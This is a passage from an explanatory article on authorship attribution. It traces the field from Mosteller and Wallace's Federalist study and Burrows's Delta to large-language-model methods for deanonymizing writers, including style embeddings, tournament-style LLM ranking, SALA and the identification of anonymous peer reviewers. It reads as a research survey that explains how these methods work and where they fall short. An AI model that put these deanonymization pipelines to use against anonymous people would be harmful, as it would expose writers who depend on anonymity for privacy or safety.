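# Large language models as tools for identifying anonymous writers

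## Authorship attribution before language models and how it is measured

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, such as how often a writer uses particular words and how they punctuate and build sentences. Its most common use is authorship attribution, which means deciding who wrote a text. Literary scholars have applied it to unsigned novels and magazine reviews, forensic linguists to wills and threatening letters, and privacy researchers to blogs.

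Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now identify anonymous writers too. They can compare texts, sometimes recognise an author whose writing was in their training data, and link an anonymous account to a person from small facts its owner accidentally revealed, which is called re-identification or deanonymization. Most of the vocabulary and standards researchers use to judge these models still come from earlier statistical methods.

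The methods that work from style all assume that individuals have their own habits of language use, so texts by one person resemble each other. *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) treats this assumption as the basis of the field. A habit is useful for identification if it varies more between people than within one person's writing. Vocabulary in general is a poor candidate because it depends on the subject. Function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions and the like) are much better, because every text is full of them whatever its subject and writers choose them with little thought. Punctuation also helps, since no two people use semicolons and dashes in quite the same way, as Laramée (2018) remarks in a tutorial. Spelling and syntax help too, as a writer may prefer "whilst" to "while" or use many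 subordinate clauses.

A single writing habit reveals very little about who wrote a text. For example, people use "since" and "because" in different proportions, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that knowing the proportion typically gives less than one bit of information about the writer. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a method has to combine many weak clues.

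### The Federalist papers

The first famous success came from two statisticians, Mosteller and Wallace (1964), who studied the Federalist papers in *Inference and Disputed Authorship*. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve essays.

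Hamilton and Madison wrote remarkably alike. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), a summary published a year before their book, Mosteller and Wallace reported that the two men's sentences in the undisputed Federalist papers averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Some individual words distinguished them better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. The rate of "war" varied widely within each man's work, depending on whether the essay was about armies or voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words contextual and regarded them as dangerous. They started with 165 words, most of them chosen to avoid this problem, and kept 30.

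To turn counts into a verdict they used Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds reads:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed count if Hamilton wrote the paper, divided by its probability if Madison did. Their illustration uses the word "also", with simplified rates of 0.25 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Suppose a paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favour Madison by about 10 to 1, while someone who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. If the 30 words occur independently of each other, the combined ratio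 is the product of their individual ratios.

Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve papers to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 210 to 1 before some later adjustments; Laramée gives the figure as 100 to 1. The exact odds are somewhat doubtful because they depend on the model of word counts. Mosteller and Wallace pointed out that, for one paper of known authorship, replacing one plausible model with another changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. They also considered only Madison and Hamilton, each writing alone, whereas Laramée notes that some later studies point to more joint writing than anyone had suspected.

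In a side study in the same work, Mosteller and Wallace picked and weighted words using about half of the papers of known authorship, then tested the result on the other half. The two candidate authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half and 4.5 on the second. "Upon" still distinguished the authors well on the second half, but words with more meaning lost most of their ability to do so. A method nearly always performs better on the texts used to build it, and subject matter is a large part of the reason.

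### Burrows's Delta

Nerbonne (2007) observes in *The Exact Analysis of Text* that later researchers kept two principles from this work. They examined very frequent words, and they combined the evidence from many words that each say little about authorship alone. The literary scholar John Burrows used both principles in Delta, a measure he published in 2002 that can compare one text with any number of candidate authors.

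For each word $i$ in a list of the most frequent words, take its relative frequency $f_i$ in a text, subtract the word's mean frequency $\mu_i$ across the whole collection, and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely the frequency varies. The result is a z-score. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the unknown text $T$ and those of a candidate $C$, over all $n$ words:

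$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad \Delta(T, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(T) - z_i(C) \right|$$

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps "the" and "of" from drowning out everything else.

This example uses three words. The rates for Hamilton and Madison are estimates from the frequency tables Mosteller and Wallace printed for 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, and the new text is invented. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

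| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Hamilton | Madison | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | 9.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 (−0.58) | 11.5 (+0.58) | 13.0 (+1.00) |
| from | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 (−0.09) | 5.8 (+0.05) | 6.8 (+0.50) |
| to | 37.8 | 6.7 | 40.7 (+0.43) | 35.0 (−0.42) | 34.0 (−0.57) |

The new text differs from Hamilton by 1.58, 0.59 and 1.00, so its Delta from him is 3.17 / 3, or 1.06. It differs from Madison by 0.42, 0.45 and 0.15, which gives 1.02 / 3, or 0.34. Madison is the closer match, almost entirely because of "by" and "to". "From" hardly separates the two men. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (Stein and Argamon, 2006) showed that Delta depends on the standard deviations but not on the means in the second column, because the means cancel when one z-score is subtracted from another.

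Real applications use more words, but the scores can still be close. Laramée ran Delta with 30 words on Federalist No. 64, which historians agree is Jay's. Jay's other papers had the lowest score, 1.535, followed by the twelve disputed papers at 1.537, Madison's at 1.61 and Hamilton's at 1.77. Laramée warns that the test cannot settle the case if a small change in the number of words changes the answer.

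Delta measures work very well on long literary texts. Evert and colleagues tested them on 75 novels by 25 authors in each of English, French and German. A variant named Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between two lists of z-scores, grouped most of the novels correctly by author. Evert and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a clear theory of why these measures work so reliably. Stein and Argamon concluded from the mathematics that Delta suits only collections of a single type of text, because it assumes that word frequencies vary in similar ways for all the authors. Comparing one person's emails with another person's novels breaks that assumption.

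### Tasks and measures

Delta always gives some candidate the lowest score, even when the real author is not among the candidates. Whether that matters depends on the task. The candidate pool is the set of people, accounts or texts in which an investigator looks for a match. In closed-set attribution the pool is sure to contain the author, as it probably did for the Federalist. In open-set attribution it may not, so a good method must be able to reject every candidate. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), a set of tests for language models, separates both from authorship verification, which means deciding whether a single candidate wrote a text. In practice this is often done by deciding whether two texts have the same author. In open-world attribution the investigator has a text and wants a name, but has no pool. This problem is harder to pose in the older framework, and Delta cannot be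 used on it because it needs samples from each candidate.

A bare accuracy figure says little unless the size of the pool comes with it. With two candidates, guessing at random succeeds half the time, and with 10,000 it almost never does. Nor does accuracy distinguish a system that guesses every time from one that keeps quiet when unsure. Researchers therefore report two figures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct identifications}}{\text{identifications made}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct identifications}}{\text{people who could be identified}}$$

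Suppose an investigator has 100 anonymous accounts, each with a true match in a pool of 10,000 people. A system gives a best guess and a confidence score for every account, and 40 guesses are right, so precision and recall are both 40%. If the investigator accepts only the 50 most confident guesses, of which 35 are right, precision rises to 70% and recall falls to 35%. With a stricter threshold, 20 guesses remain and 18 are right, so precision is 90% and recall is 18%.

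The last pair of numbers is the kind that matters most for privacy. The system's recall at 90% precision is 18%, meaning that it correctly identifies about one person in five or six, and one in ten of its guesses is wrong. The example favors the system because every account has a match in the pool. With a lower base rate, meaning a smaller share of accounts with a match, more of the guesses would be wrong. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports recall at 90% and 99% precision.

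### One hundred thousand blogs

For a long time, attribution involved a few candidate authors, or a few hundred at most. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) raised the number to 100,000. Narayanan had earlier helped link anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles, and the 2012 paper tested whether prose alone could identify people.

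The team took 100,000 blogs, removed three random posts from one of them, and asked a program which blog the posts came from. The program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers. Some were simple, such as the frequency of words in capitals or the number of words that occur only once, and others described the grammatical structure of the sentences. To keep subject matter out, the program counted no individual words except function words, and the team removed signatures and markup. The program learned a profile of each blogger from an average of about 20 posts, then ranked all the bloggers by how closely they matched the three anonymous posts.

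The top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 by chance. The right blogger was among the top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. Narayanan argued that the top-20 figure matters because a real investigator would treat the ranking as a shortlist, then check it by hand against topic, location or login times. For bloggers with 40 to 50 known posts, the top guess was right 30 to 35% of the time.

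The program could also decline to answer. Keeping only its confident guesses raised precision from 20% to over 80% but halved recall to 10%, or about 10,000 people in a pool of this size.

These figures come from matching posts to the blogs they were taken from, which are likely to share their subject, mood and period, so the team also ran a harder test. From 3.5 million Google profiles they found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, and tried to use one blog in each pair to find the other among the remaining 99,999. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Confident guesses were right a little over half the time, again with recall cut in half. This test is closer to the situation of someone who writes about cooking under their own name and about politics under another, and it is probably the fairer benchmark of how well style alone could identify a writer in 2012.

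### The PAN tasks and the problem of topic

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare when each uses its own texts. PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics that began in 2007, gives every team the same data and scoring. Several of its tasks used fan fiction, stories by amateurs set in the worlds of existing books, films or games. Each world is called a "fandom", and many fans write in more than one.

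That made it possible to separate author from subject. In PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2019*, all the texts of unknown authorship came from one fandom and all the known samples from others. Without this separation, a program could match two stories because both mention the same wizard, and score well without learning anything about style. It would then fail when a writer changed subject. The previous year's task, PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2018*, was closed-set, with a fixed list of candidates.

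PAN then moved to verification. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which thirteen systems from ten teams judged whether pairs of stories had the same author. The dataset was much larger than earlier ones so that teams could try methods that need a lot of training text. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* offered 53,000 pairs. One of its simple baselines compared how often each three-character sequence occurred in the two texts, which captures word endings and punctuation, among other features.

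Wen and colleagues built a stricter version of the same control for language models. They paired newspaper articles by one author on different topics, and articles by different authors on the same topic, so that a system relying on subject matter would tend to get both kinds of pair wrong. The PAN competitions have since turned largely to machine-written text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) lists five tasks, including the detection of AI-generated writing and of AI-assisted plagiarism. The task closest to authorship attribution is the analysis of style in documents with several authors.

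Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* that older benchmarks often had only tens of candidates, each with labelled writing samples. An anonymous forum or a peer-review system, by contrast, may have tens of thousands of writers and no labelled samples for any of them.

### What a large language model adds

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, its developers run it over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights retain a good deal about this text, including how some people write, though they don't store it as an orderly collection of documents. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. A user then supplies a prompt, which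 contains an instruction and any material to work on, such as two anonymous posts. The model answers without changing its weights, so nobody needs to build a profile of each author first, as Narayanan's team did. Models can also turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect meaning, but researchers have trained style embeddings that place texts by the same author close together. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they do, and more effort costs more but often helps with hard comparisons. Lermen and colleagues use embeddings to narrow a large pool to a shortlist, then a reasoning model to choose from it or decline to answer.

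## Comparing texts to find a shared author

The methods in this section compare an anonymous text with other texts, at least one of which may have the same author. A model can sometimes name an author without any texts to compare, but that is a separate ability. These methods differ from Delta mainly in how they get their features. Burrows counted frequent words because he expected them to reveal style. A neural network learns its features by adjusting its weights on examples, and nobody can fully list those features afterwards.

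### Style embeddings

For style embeddings, closeness usually means the cosine of the angle between two texts' lists of numbers, as in Cosine Delta. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

A neural network computes these lists, and developers build it by contrastive training. They collect texts from many accounts and take one text $a$, a second text $p$ from the same account, and several texts $n$ from other accounts. The training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss such as this one, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much small differences matter:

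$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and the similarity between $a$ and the text by the same author is at first 0.6, while its similarities to texts by two other people are 0.7 and 0.2. The fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.32. If training changes the three similarities to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. Over millions of such steps, texts by the same author become more similar to the network and texts by different authors become less similar. The network can then compare texts by people who were not in the training data, so an investigator doesn't have to train anything.

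A widely used example is LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. Its developers trained one version on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LUAR can combine several excerpts by one person into a single list of numbers. The developers tested how well it transferred between Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction.

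Comparisons are much more accurate with more excerpts from each side. *PersonalBench* (2026) applied the Reddit-trained LUAR to blogs, using 2,500 pairs by the same author and 2,500 pairs by different authors. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance. LUAR scored 0.76 with one post from each side and 0.96 with five. A simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.54 on single posts. Five posts show a person's habits more reliably than one, which is also why Delta works best on novels.

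An AUC of 0.96 describes performance on pairs of texts, and finding an author in a large pool of candidates is much harder. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models, without further training, on texts in ten languages. The best model at verification, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejected 7.6% of same-author pairs. When the same model searched 21,808 candidate texts, it placed a text by the right author in its top five for only 24.7% of queries.

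The gap comes from the number of candidates. If a model wrongly accepts 7.6% of 21,808 candidates, it returns about 1,650 false matches for each anonymous text. The error rate may be somewhat higher when all the texts are in one language, since many of the wrong candidates in AuthBench were in a different language from the query and should have been easy to reject.

The best model for searching, a general-purpose embedding model, reached 25.8%. A baseline that compared sequences of three to five characters reached 19.7%, so decades of progress in language modelling added only about six percentage points here. These texts are hard to attribute, though, because more than half have 100 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word) and the average author contributed fewer than three texts. Results also varied widely by language. The embedding model succeeded on 42% of Chinese queries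 and 19% of Russian ones.

### When the embedding learns the subject

Contrastive training rewards the network for using anything that tells authors apart, including their topics. If one Reddit user discusses motorcycles and another knitting, the network can reduce its loss by recognising those topics. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which studies embeddings like LUAR's, acknowledges that no training process is guaranteed to capture style alone. Its remedy is to train on very diverse authors, so that the network may learn habits that persist when topics change.

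Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, instead changed the training examples, taking the texts by other authors from the same conversation as the original text. Two people arguing in one thread about motorcycles both mention motorcycles, so the network has to find some other difference. The researchers also tested a network trained without this control. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey updated in September 2026, reports that this network's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation. Most of its apparent skill had therefore come from the subject.

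Wegmann's team also made each network choose between a text with the same style and a text with the same content. The uncontrolled network chose the matching style 24% of the time and the controlled one 42%. The controlled network did better, but choosing at random would give 50%, so it still favored content over style.

Reducing the influence of subject matter can make a model worse at finding an author's other texts. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a collection of 96 datasets for testing style embeddings, includes a test of how well models find these texts in a pool. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text, multiplied by 100. LUAR scored 77.6 and the conversation-controlled embedding 45.9. A plain list of function-word frequencies scored 43.1, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose model, scored 35.2. LUAR's lead may come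 partly from subject matter, because texts by the same author can share a topic in the benchmark's retrieval sets. That may not matter to an investigator who only wants to find the person, but it is a drawback when a person writes about different things under different names.

How the program compares two texts can matter as much as what the network learned. In an experiment that Wang describes, Kulumba and colleagues trained two models from the same pretrained network, with the same data and loss. One averaged everything it computed about a text into a single list of numbers. The other kept a separate list for each small stretch of text and matched stretches of one text with stretches of the other. The first method placed the right author's text in the top 20 for 12.1% of queries, and the second did so for 49.7%. Averaging seems to obscure habits that appear in only a few places.

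### A language model for each author

Another approach trains a separate language model on each candidate's writing and asks which model predicts the anonymous text best. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the score for candidate $C$ is the average log-probability per token:

$$\text{score}(T, C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_C(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $p_C$ is the probability that the candidate's model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. Papers often report this score with its sign reversed, as cross-entropy loss, in which case the method picks the candidate with the lowest loss.

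For example, model A might give the tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05, while model B gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.02. The average log-probabilities are −1.90 for A and −2.36 for B, so the method picks A. The products of the probabilities differ by a factor of 6.25, which is a likelihood ratio of the kind Mosteller and Wallace used. They had to assume that words occur independently, while a language model takes the preceding words into account.

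Small differences per token add up quickly. A log-likelihood advantage of 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a likelihood ratio of $e^{50}$, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. Such odds are not believable because they hold only if the model of the writing is right, as Mosteller and Wallace said of their own odds.

The idea is older than large language models. Wang traces it through compression programs in 2003 and a small neural network that won the English and Greek verification tasks at PAN in 2015. That network did poorly on the Dutch texts, which its creator blamed on the large difference in genre between the known and unknown writing.

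Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tried the method on eight novelists: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author, they held back one book and trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 643,041 tokens from the others. They started from random weights so that no model had already been trained on the held-back book. They stopped training each model when its loss on its own author fell to 3.0, because a model trained for longer might predict every author's books better and distort the comparison.

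They repeated this ten times with different held-back books and samples. Each author's own model gave the held-back book the lowest loss every time, so the attributions were 100% accurate. Most models distinguished their author from the others after one or two passes through the training data, but Twain's took 77.

The researchers then tested the fifteenth book in the Oz series, which the publisher had credited to Baum but which scholars now believe Thompson wrote. The model trained on Thompson's books predicted its text better than the model trained on Baum's. The two writers had similar styles by this measure, so this test was harder than telling Austen from Thompson. As a check, the researchers also tested both models on one book by each writer set outside Oz, and the model trained on the book's author again predicted it better.

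To find out what the models had learned, Stropkay and colleagues trained new ones on altered versions of the books. The models reliably distinguished 6 of the 8 authors when function words were blanked out, 5 when everything except function words was blanked out, and 3 when each word was replaced by its part of speech. Style and subject therefore both contributed to the perfect score. Names could have helped too, since Twain's books in the sample include *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn*, which share characters.

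The experiment does not show whether the method would work in most practical cases. Few anonymous writers leave behind hundreds of thousands of words under their own name, and the unknown text here was a whole book. Training a model for each of 10,000 candidates would also be expensive. On shorter texts, the advantage over simpler methods is less clear. Wang reports that adapted GPT-2 models did better than counts of short word or character sequences on one set of blogs but worse on a set of news stories.

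### Asking a model to compare

The first prompted comparisons needed no training. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 blog posts and emails and asked which candidate had written an unknown text. GPT-4 did better than the older methods they compared it with, but its accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. Wang notes that with ten candidate bloggers, telling GPT-4 Turbo to attend to linguistic features raised its score from 36.67 to 86.67 out of 100, though this came from only three repetitions. Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 20 lowered the score by 24 points.

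In AIDBench, Wen and colleagues extended such tests to research papers and reviews, and added a retrieval step for when the candidate texts would not all fit into one prompt. Showing a model many texts at once worked worse as the number of authors grew. When Zhang and Zhang ran this kind of prompt on research papers with an open model, its first choice was right 70% of the time with two authors and 13% with five, which is no better than guessing.

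The models in these studies are long out of date, but a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did worse than an embedding model on a small retrieval task in 2026. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the embedding model, LUAR, ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, which used at least 750 times as much computation. The comparison provides little evidence about models released since then, or about how GPT-5.2 would perform if it worked through the candidates in stages.

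### The tournament method

In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zhang and Zhang described a method built around such stages. It gives the model no more than a few texts at a time.

1. An embedding model compares the anonymous text with the whole pool and keeps the most similar texts. For the peer reviews described below, it kept 2,000.
2. The program shuffles these texts and divides them into groups of ten.
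3. A language model reads the anonymous text and one group, and picks the texts most likely to have the same author. The others drop out.
4. The program forms new groups from the survivors and repeats the comparison until only a short list remains. Texts earn points for surviving, and later rounds earn more.
5. The whole tournament runs five times with different random groups. The final ranking adds up the points from all five.

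A simplified version with one winner per group and no filter shows the costs and risks. With 10,000 candidates, the first round takes 1,000 calls to the model and leaves 1,000 texts. The next rounds take 100, 10 and 1 calls, so the total is 1,111. Suppose the true match wins its group with probability 0.9 each time. It must win four times in a row, and the probability of that is:

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

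A model that is right nine times out of ten would lose the true match in about a third of tournaments. Voting over several runs recovers many of these lost matches. If errors are independent across five runs, the true match wins at least three runs 77% of the time. It wins at least two 95% of the time, which is enough to win the vote if a different wrong text wins each of the other runs.

Voting corrects only random errors. If someone else in the pool writes much like the author, or about the same subject, the model may prefer that person's text to the author's in every comparison, and more runs will repeat the mistake. The filter creates a similar problem, because a true match that it discards is missing from every run. The filter may well select partly by topic, since its embeddings come from a family of models designed to match sentences by meaning, although Zhang and Zhang describe them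 as stylistic.

The paper's actual method tolerates more error than the simplified one. It keeps two texts from each group, so the true match can advance even if it is the second choice, and it stops when 20 or fewer texts remain. Starting from 2,000 texts, each run takes 248 calls. The paper estimates that a run costs about a dollar and takes two to three minutes.

The most realistic test used anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, for 2023 to 2025. Outsiders couldn't check the answers because conferences keep reviewers' names secret, so nine reviewers volunteered to enter 25 of their own reviews and report which of the 20 results for each they had also written. The other two tests used public collections with known authors, one of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and one of personal blogs. In all three tests, a search succeeds if at least one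 text by the same author appears in the top 5 or top 20 results. The chance figures for emails and blogs below come from applying the paper's formula for random guessing to the size of each collection.

| Texts | Pool | Top 5 | Chance | Top 20 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | tens of thousands | 28% | 0.03% | 44% | 0.13% |
| Enron emails | 8,700 | 74% | 2.8% | 88% | 11% |
| Blog posts | 15,000 | 74% | 0.3% | 94% | 1.2% |

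The review result is far above chance, but it rests on only 25 cases. The method succeeded in 7 of them (28%), which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 48%. That interval is too narrow, because nine people supplied all the cases and one person's reviews may be unusually easy to match. The result also depends on volunteers reporting honestly. The method linked anonymous reviews only to other anonymous reviews. To learn a reviewer's name, an attacker would need a signed text, and people probably write signed papers and blog posts rather differently from reviews.

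The email and blog tests are easier than they look because the pool held nine other posts by each blogger and 49 other emails by each Enron employee, and finding any one of them counted as a success. The instructions for emails also directed the model to greetings and sign-offs. If those contained the writer's name, the task was much easier than attributing an unsigned text.

When Zhang and Zhang replaced the staged design with a single round of groups, scoring all the blog posts and eliminating none, the top-5 rate fell from 74% to 40%. Comparing the strongest candidates with each other evidently matters. The large-pool tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model now several generations old. A current model would probably do better, but these tests don't measure by how much.

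### Giving the model measured features

The tournament leaves the model to judge style from the text alone. A separate study, *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang, 2026), found that this could fail badly. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of news articles, it kept finding large differences in style even when both articles were formal in tone.

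The SALA method first uses ordinary software to measure features of both texts, including average word length, sentence length, punctuation, the share of words that occur only once and a readability score. GPT-4.1 adds a short description of the style and then uses the measurements to estimate how likely the texts are to have the same author. For candidates with many articles, the system averages the measurements into a profile, much as older methods did.

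In the main test the system had to pick out articles by particular journalists from a set in which half the articles were by other people. The score is F1, a combined measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. With up to 500 sample articles per journalist, the results were:

| Method | One target | Three targets | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.500 | 0.167 | n/a |
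| GPT-4.1 without measurements | 0.681 | 0.198 | n/a |
| SALA | 0.827 | 0.595 | 0.363 |

The embedding scores hardly changed with the number of samples, so they are probably what a useless method would get. Compared with those scores, SALA's 0.827 is a solid result, and the measurements clearly helped. But SALA needed a lot of writing. With ten sample articles it scored 0.674 for one target, and adding more articles kept helping until around 300.

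SALA counts the total number of distinct words, function words and punctuation marks in an article. All three totals rise with the article's length, so they are weaker evidence of style than they seem. A journalist could be easy to recognise just because they always write short reports. Editors also revise news articles, so part of what the system measured may be the newspaper's style rather than the journalist's. The tests covered only news in English.

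The same agent also tried to identify who wrote each article without a list of targets. When it had to find candidates through web search and GPT-4.1's own knowledge, its list of 20 included the true author in 1.2% of cases, and the full process never produced a correct answer. With a database of journalists and their articles, the list included the author in 78.1% of cases, and the system ranked the right person first for 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%. The second test was not fully open-world, because the database was a candidate pool that the investigator had prepared in advance. SALA's developers also used the measurements to guide rewriting that hides an author's identity.

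### Candidates known only by name

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, August 2026) tested whether models could identify a paper's author without writing samples from the candidates. Each model received the title and abstract of a scientific paper and ranked the names of five researchers, one of whom was an author. The other four usually worked on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 40% for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 11% for human researchers.

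The model results come from a collection of more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. Gloire and Mitra also removed papers with earlier public versions. When they manually checked 200 of the remaining papers, 0.5% had an earlier public version. Memorization of who wrote each paper is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The human figure is much less reliable. It comes from 20 graduate researchers who each judged five papers. They did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing among five names, by more than bad luck easily explains, and ranked the true author last 39% of the time. Perhaps more familiar names among the wrong candidates misled them, or perhaps converting their confidence scores into rankings introduced an error. The models' doubling of the chance rate is therefore better evidence of their ability than their fourfold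 lead over these participants. Senior scientists who know the people in their own field might do much better.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of wrong candidates. Qwen's rose to 69% when they came from unrelated fields, and Llama's fell to 37% when a different database supplied closer matches in topic. This suggests that the models relied mostly on what each researcher was known to study. They must have learned this in training, because the candidates were identified only by name. An abstract usually has several authors, and the test normally counted only the last one listed as the true author, even though that person may not have written any of it.

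## Naming the author of a single text from what a model learned in training

Gloire and Mitra gave their models five names to choose from because, in their first attempts without a list, the models' answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. By late 2026, stronger models could often name an author without a list, a task called open-world attribution. The user supplies one unsigned text and asks who wrote it. The model has no writing samples to compare it with and no web access, so it has to rely on what it learned about writers in training.

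### Passages from famous novels

The first tests used classic books. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) split ten popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into passages of 400 words. They asked three open models to name the author of each passage and checked up to 162 answers per book by hand. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, was right 74% of the time on average. It was right for every passage from *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*, but for only 10 to 29% of the passages from three novels by the eighteenth-century writer Tobias Smollett.

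Mixtral nearly always gave a name. For 162 passages from Smollett's *Roderick Random*, it gave the right name 17 times, a wrong name 141 times and no name 4 times. Popularity on Project Gutenberg does not explain the difference, because Smollett's novels each had about twice as many downloads as *Great Expectations*. Adewumi and colleagues left the cause as an open question. One likely reason is that there is far more quotation and discussion of Dickens online than of Smollett.

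*Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) used much shorter excerpts, single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights named the right author for 33% of them. It correctly attributed 88% of the sentences by Dickens and 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist whom few people read today. Accuracy correlated (0.65) with the length of an author's Wikipedia page, which Hicke and Mimno used as a measure of fame.

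They concluded that Llama had memorised many of the books, but this depends on their assumption that the model was unlikely to have learned each author's general style. When they trained it further on labelled sentences from the same 27 authors, its accuracy on Corelli rose to 62%, so her writing was recognisable once the model had been trained on enough of it. Its accuracy on Dickens fell to 44%, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of what it had memorised.

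Neither study shows whether a model can recognise the writer of a text it hasn't seen, because these novels had been online for years. Some writers have tested this with their own work. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude and ChatGPT a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and both named her. But Piper has published a great deal under her own name, and a few successes don't show how often the models fail.

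### Texts whose authors no model could have memorised

In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published the first large test on new texts, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked who wrote each. Most of the texts are peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

| Texts | Number | Where they came from |
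|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 3,342 anonymous reviewers |
| Other private reviews | 398 | Six researchers, writing for 26 conferences and workshops between 2015 and 2026 |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 47 journals that publish reviews, including 90 reviews from *Nature* and related journals |
| Papers | 120 | New papers on language technology |
| Stories | 206 | Short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors |
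| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 870 users of 32 subreddits, the topic forums that make up Reddit |

A model could not have memorised who wrote the reviews in the two private collections, because nobody ever published that information. One of the paper's coauthors, who had been a program chair of ICML 2020, ran the test on that conference's reviews himself, so the rest of the team never saw them. Four of the coauthors and two doctoral students contributed their own reviews to the other collection.

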